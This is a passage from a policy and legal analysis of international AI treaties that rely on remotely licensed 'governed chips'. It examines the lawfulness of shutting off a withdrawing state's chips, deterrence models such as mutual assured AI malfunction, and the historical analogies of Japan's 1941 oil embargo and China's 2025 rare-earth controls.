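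Under the draft treaty that accompanied the book If Anyone Builds It, members would agree that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence and that such action is not aggression. A state that left the treaty would probably no longer be bound by that agreement. Even between members, a treaty cannot authorise actual aggression, because the ban on aggression is one of the few rules states cannot set aside by agreement.

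### What the Security Council could authorise

The UN Security Council could make the disabling lawful. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can declare that a situation threatens peace and order measures in response, without finding that anyone has broken the law. It could therefore require A to keep its chips switched off, or authorise others to disable them, even if A had left the agreement lawfully. Members' duties under the Charter also take priority over their duties under other treaties, so a trade agreement with A would not prevent them from carrying out the measures.

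The US, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a resolution in the UN Security Council. So the council could help against most other countries, but not against the US or China, whose departure would matter most.

### Hospitals and other civilian users

Countermeasures must not violate fundamental human rights. The International Law Commission cites a UN committee's distinction between putting pressure on a country's leaders and making its most vulnerable people suffer. If A's hospitals relied on governed chips to read scans or dispatch ambulances, a general shutdown would be hard to defend even if A had cheated.

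Refusing licences isn't subject to the same conditions, but the remaining parties would be wise to keep licensing chips in hospitals and emergency services, because this would weaken any claim that they were coercing A's population. Where hospitals share chips with AI developers in a cloud data centre, a baseline ruleset that permits only approved work would fit the law better than a lock that stops the whole chip.

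Foreigners may own some of the chips too. If a Japanese company ran a data centre in A, A's violation would not excuse breaching duties owed to Japan. Japan would have no claim merely because one of its companies lost business, but it might have one if the shutdown violated an investment treaty.

### The company that holds the keys

A chipmaker, rather than a government, might issue the licences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips need periodic authorisation from the compute provider. If that company stopped renewing licences for its own commercial reasons, A's customers might have a claim for breach of contract, but A would usually have no claim against the company's home state.

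A government cannot avoid responsibility by ordering a company to disable the chips. Under Article 8 of the State Responsibility Articles, conduct that a state instructs, directs or controls counts as the state's own. Braverman applied this principle to unlawful cyber operations that a state directs through a criminal gang or a corporation. If it would be unlawful for the United States to send a shutdown command itself, it would also be unlawful for it to order Nvidia to send one.

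Ansari mentions proposals that would require several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone disabled a chip, though nobody has worked out the details. This might prevent abuse, but it would not help much with the legal problem either, because each government that approved an unlawful shutdown could be responsible for it.

The company would also need protection at home and abroad. A's courts might order the company's local subsidiary to restore the licences, or seize its property to compensate customers. Member states could reduce that risk by passing laws that forbid licences for former members and by promising to cover the company's losses. The company could also state in every sales contract that buyers are not entitled to a licence after their country leaves the agreement.

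### The wording that would help most

The most useful clause would be short:

> Only chips in a party's territory may receive operating licences. When a party's withdrawal takes effect, its licences lapse, and no other party has a duty to renew them.

This clause would settle whether the remaining parties owed A anything after it left. A could not reasonably call non-renewal a surprise or a punishment, because the rule would apply automatically to every state that withdrew. The clause could also take priority over the members' trade and investment treaties with one another, and it could let hospitals keep their licences. Governments might accept such a clause more readily than a permanent kill switch, because it would not require A to keep accepting commands sent under a treaty it had left.

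For a shutdown command to be lawful, the treaty would need a *survival clause*, which keeps particular duties in force after a state leaves. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, for example, a country that withdraws must keep protecting existing foreign investments for 20 years. Italy left at the start of 2016, and a British oil company still brought a claim against it the following year. Nuclear trade offers a precedent for keeping rights over hardware. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back nuclear equipment if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

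An AI treaty could allow the remaining parties to disable a former member's governed chips for up to 60 days at a time during the five years after its exit, by the end of which most of the chips would be obsolete. Because consent covers only acts within its limits, the treaty would have to specify who could send the command, which chips it could reach and how the former member could challenge it before a tribunal. A right to destroy the chips would be much easier to challenge in court, and the remaining parties would gain little from destroying them if they could keep them switched off.

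A survival clause should also forbid a former member from tampering with the locks. If A then tried to break them, it would commit a new wrong, and the remaining members could respond with countermeasures. Without this ban, A could lawfully start dismantling the locks on its own chips the day after it left.

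## Whether the threat of shutdown deters withdrawal or provokes conflict

If the threat of switching off a departing member's chips persuaded every member to stay, it would never have to be carried out. But a government that fears a shutdown may secretly prepare to defeat it, or retaliate if it happens.

### Hostages and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government can gain by limiting its own freedom. Other governments have little reason to trust a promise that it could break without consequence. They have more reason if it has arranged to suffer for breaking the promise, as rulers once did by exchanging hostages. A state that lets foreigners control whether its chips run makes its promise to stay in the agreement more believable, so its rivals can more safely hold back as well.

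In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business. A manufacturer may refuse to build special equipment for a single customer, because the customer could cancel the order. If the customer first hands over something it would forfeit by cancelling, the manufacturer can go ahead. But the manufacturer might then find a pretext to keep what it holds. Williamson imagined a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one abroad as a hostage. The king should send the plainer one, because the foreign king will be less tempted to keep her.

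A good hostage is therefore valuable to the side that gives it and of little value to the side that holds it. A rival's chips meet only the first condition. The keyholder can't use them, but in an AI race it gains an advantage whenever they stop working.

Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance. Someone who hears "one more step and I shoot" has no reason to stop unless he thinks stopping will keep him safe. Members of an AI agreement would likewise need to believe that their chips would keep running as long as they stayed and complied. After the H20 dispute, China would find it hard to trust an American keyholder to keep them running.

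### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Aarne and Petrie suggest an arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power by refusing it operating licences. They don't expect either bloc to do this regularly. This power would mainly give a state that was falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

They call this a less explosive variant of *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival closing in on superintelligence would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. Expecting this response should deter every state from trying to dominate the others through AI.

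Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the trigger for MAIM. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could reach full automation without any clear moment when it did so. Foreign spies might also miss the change, which is the central argument of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

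Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections allow months to years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold.

Another criticism is that sabotage would only cause delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. A government that believes its survival is at stake might accept such losses and carry on. Its rivals would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make war more likely.

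In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that a state that abandons its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still force the state to spend money on protection, and that continuing would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but Hendrycks and Khoja largely concede that the threat would not deter a determined state.

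Chip locks avoid some of these problems. The trigger would be clear, because everyone would know the date a state's membership ended. The RAND objection is also weaker, because members could use their chips for all permitted work and would lose that use if they left. But a lock only delays a state that can break it or replace its chips.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a threat deters only if key decision-makers believe in it beforehand. This applies to both sabotage and locks. A leader who thinks the engineers can defeat the lock in a week will not be afraid of it, even if they can't.

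### When leaving would pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when a state would keep to an agreement. Two equal powers either cooperate or race, and a state has no reason to defect as long as:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race, compared with life under the agreement, which counts as 1.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
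- **P(W|D)** is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect.

Losing the race and a catastrophe both count as 0, so the left side is the payoff a state can expect from defecting. The 1 on the right is its payoff from staying in the agreement.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Defecting then makes sense only if the state's chance of winning is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74 (odds of almost three to one).

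| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | The state stays if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.37 |

If winning is worth 2, slightly better than even odds of winning are enough to make defection attractive. The example's reassuring result therefore depends on the figure of 1.5, which is a guess. Aarne and Petrie say a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put U(W) between 2 and 10. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between such a state and one that is content with what it has.

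When the risk of catastrophe is high enough, defecting is not worthwhile, even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1 ÷ U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning, but their own condition gives 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). If winning is worth 1.5, the threshold is a risk of one-third rather than two-thirds, so defecting stops being worthwhile at a lower risk than they state. If winning is worth more than 2, the correct threshold is higher than theirs.

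They acknowledge that most governments would rather lose to a rival than see everyone destroyed. If defeat were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61, because a state would risk less by racing.

In this model, a lock works by reducing P(W|D), a state's chance of winning if it leaves. If a state thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning with all its chips running, leaving is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, so it leaves. If the delay from a lockout would cut that chance to 60 per cent, leaving is worth only 0.81, so the state stays. But if winning is worth 2 rather than 1.5, leaving is worth 1.08 even with a 60 per cent chance, and the state leaves despite the lock.

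The other members could also persuade the first of these states to stay without any lock by making membership a little over 8 per cent more valuable to it. MIRI suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial AI work. Offering such a benefit would not risk starting a war, though a state that badly wanted to win would need a far larger benefit to stay.

### Why open withdrawal is different

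The model describes a state that defects in secret and benefits from the time before anyone notices. A state that announces its withdrawal loses that advantage. If the two sides are equal and the others respond at once, the withdrawing state's chance of winning should be close to one half, and a lock would lower it further. In this respect, the model suggests that open withdrawal is easier to deter than cheating.

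However, a state that leaves openly has often become unhappy with the agreement, perhaps because it thinks the others are cheating or the rules favour a rival. If membership is now worth only 0.7 to it, the limit in the main example falls to 0.7 ÷ 1.35, or 0.52, so a slightly better than even chance of winning would be enough to make it leave.

A country might also quit the agreement over an unrelated quarrel or an intrusive inspection, with no plans to race for powerful AI. A lockout could then convince it that it needed powerful AI of its own.

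In the model, any increase in P(doom) is also a reason to stay, so a threat that makes war more likely would seem to strengthen the agreement. Suppose a lock halves the chance that a state leaves, from 20 to 10 per cent, but triples the risk of catastrophe if it does leave, from 10 to 30 per cent. The lock deters withdrawal, but the overall risk of catastrophe rises from 2 to 3 per cent.

Other models have worse outcomes. In the simplest version of RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the US and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Allowing pre-emptive strikes makes this worse, though adding dangers that both countries share makes some cooperation possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) accounts for one side being ahead of the other, which Aarne and Petrie's basic model leaves out. The leading state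 may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

### How the threat could backfire

A state might secretly break the locks on its chips, or stockpile chips, before it gives notice of withdrawal. The other parties would know this, so they might take any notice as a sign that the state had already broken its locks. A government that only wanted to leave could then face the response meant for one that had cheated.

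A sudden shutdown could also look like the start of a war, especially if the state's air defences or intelligence agencies used governed chips. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals can easily disagree about which is stronger. Licences that expire on a known date would cause less alarm than a shutdown command sent without warning.

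The state could retaliate in areas other than chips, by withholding minerals or machine parts or by attacking the keyholder's computer networks. A keyholder that expected this might not carry out its shutdown threat, and a state that realised this would have less to fear from leaving.

The keyholder may instead be tempted to act too soon. Schelling described an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Similarly, a keyholder may worry that its rival is close to breaking the lock, which would make its threat useless.

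Suppose an unnecessary shutdown would cost the keyholder 1 unit in retaliation and lost trust, while a rival that left with working chips would cost it 10. A shutdown today would work 90 per cent of the time. In a month, after the rival's engineers have learned more about the lock, it would work only half the time. If *q* is the chance that the rival will leave at the end of the month, the expected costs are:

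- acting now: 1 + *q* × 0.1 × 10
- waiting to see: *q* × (1 + 0.5 × 10)

The keyholder does better by acting now once *q* is above 20 per cent, a level of suspicion that two rivals could easily reach during a quarrel. If the lock had an 80 per cent chance of still working after a month, *q* would have to exceed 50 per cent. A durable lock therefore gives the keyholder more reason to wait, as well as delaying the rival for longer.

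Nuclear powers feel less pressure to strike first because the victim could still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that an AI race offers no such protection, since the winner would dominate the loser completely. Reciprocal licences could provide some. A state whose chips had stopped could refuse to renew its rival's licences, which takes no computing power. But this protection would disappear once the rival had unlocked its own chips, so each side would watch the other anxiously for signs of this.

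### What war games suggest

No public war game or survey appears to have tested what happens when a state is locked out after leaving an AI agreement. The closest exercises concern sabotage and AI races without a treaty.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments and technology companies. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying extremely powerful AI. Chip supply interruptions tend to slow AI progress without stopping it, and to make relations between the teams less stable.

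In the tabletop exercises that MIRI discusses, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The result was fairly stable, and both sides continued AI development more slowly. MIRI's analyst had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halt development altogether, but noted that the sample was small.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the US government should react to advanced AI. Players who believed that the first country to get advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Officials who had signed a treaty to prevent superintelligence would probably hold the same belief.

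Players in these exercises don't have to live with the consequences, so they may be more willing to attack than real leaders. The exercises are better evidence of which beliefs push people towards force than of how often governments would use it. In August, CNAS (2026) recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI. If that exercise included a treaty with expiring licences, it would directly test whether the threat of shutdown deters withdrawal or provokes conflict.

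### Japan's oil in 1941

The American oil embargo of 1941 is the best-known case of a cut-off that ended in war. Japan produced less than a tenth of the oil it used and bought about 80 per cent of its supply from the United States.

On July 2, 1941, Japan's leaders decided to move into southern Indochina, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The US froze Japanese assets on July 26 and suspended licences for oil exports on August 1. In practice no more American oil reached Japan, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut off trade.

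The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that oil stocks would last about two years, or 18 months if Japan went to war. On September 6 Japan's leaders decided to prepare for war and set a deadline of about early October for diplomacy. On November 5 they decided to attack in early December if the talks failed. Japan offered to pull its troops out of southern Indochina in return for oil and other concessions, but on November 26 the US called for Japan to withdraw from China and all of Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 134 days after the asset freeze.

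Historians disagree about whether the US government meant to cut off all oil to Japan in 1941. Irvine Anderson, in *The 1941 De Facto Embargo on Oil to Japan* (1975), argued that President Roosevelt intended to let some through, and that officials under Dean Acheson blocked it by refusing to release Japan's frozen money. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), argued that the cutoff was deliberate and meant to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union.

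Scholars also disagree about how far the US embargo on Japan caused the war. In *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), Scott Sagan argued that Japan's leaders made a considered choice between bad options, after the embargo had made waiting look worse than fighting. Eri Hotta, in *Japan 1941* (2013), laid more of the blame on the leaders, who doubted they could win but would not take responsibility for backing down.

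The decision of July 2 shows that Japan was willing to risk war before it lost its oil. But the embargo gave its leaders a deadline. They had enough fuel to fight but knew they would have less each month, and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies were within reach of their navy.

A locked-out state could face a similar deadline within days. Its remaining licences would be most useful on the day it left, and it might see Taiwan's chip factories as a way to replace the chips it had lost. The factories would be less valuable to capture than an oilfield, though, because their machines depend on ASML's support.

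### China's rare earths in 2025

China refines around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside cars, missiles and factory machines. On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Exports were still allowed, but China was slow to approve them.

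Manufacturers felt the effects within weeks because many kept only small stocks. China's magnet exports in May were 74 per cent lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan, and some European suppliers halted production lines.

The US first retaliated by restricting exports to China of chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engine parts. Negotiators then met in London and agreed on a framework on June 10, which was 67 days after China's controls began. China's magnet exports more than doubled in June, and in early July the US lifted its limits on chip-design software.

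The truce was fragile. In late September the US extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies it had already blacklisted. China announced much broader rare-earth controls on October 9, and Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. After the two presidents met in South Korea on October 30, both governments suspended their newest export rules for a year, but China kept its April licensing system.

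China's rare-earth controls won concessions without a war, but they pushed its customers to look for other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Chip locks would probably push buyers to look for other suppliers too, as the H20 dispute suggested.

### What would tip the balance

Both cut-offs were reversible, since oil and magnets could start moving again as soon as a government approved the shipments. American oil could have returned within weeks, but that did not prevent the war. Reversibility is still necessary, because a state whose chips have been destroyed gains nothing by giving in.

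Reciprocity seems to have mattered more. In 2025 each side could hurt the other economically, so they had concessions to trade. Japan had nothing comparable to withhold from the United States in 1941, and its strongest means of retaliation was its navy. Two powers that licensed each other's chips would have a peaceful way to retaliate. A small state with no licensing key of its own would lack that option, although it would also be less able to start a major war.

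Gradual pressure can help or harm, depending on how the other side uses the time. The US restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal to Japan in 1940, a year before the full embargo, and Japan used that year to look for other suppliers. Under an AI agreement, the remaining parties could begin by refusing licences for the withdrawing state's largest training clusters and keep licensing its other chips while they negotiated. That would avoid the shock of a general shutdown, but only if the state couldn't hoard licences or combine its smaller clusters.

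Remaining stocks are most dangerous when they are large enough to gamble with and certain to shrink. Japan's 18 months of oil met both conditions. A week of licences for a million chips might also meet them, because the state could complete a very large training run before the licences expired. Licences lasting only a few hours would leave it much less to gamble with. Hidden and unlicensed chips make a lockout easier to bear, so they make the state less likely to panic but also weaken the deterrent.

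Governments could also make a rival's lead less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry harder to disrupt, so that the US doesn't have to rely on reaching advanced AI first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to leave an agreement in a panic, or to shut down someone else's chips because of a suspicion.

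Most of all, a state that has left needs a way back that its leaders could accept. The American demand that Japan leave China, however justified, would have required Japan to give up a war it had been fighting for four years. The remaining parties to an AI agreement would do better to ask only for a return to the AI limits, and to promise new licences within days of it. They would still have to inspect what the state had done outside the agreement and insist that it delete any forbidden model. Otherwise a state could leave, train a forbidden model while its remaining licences lasted, and rejoin the following week.
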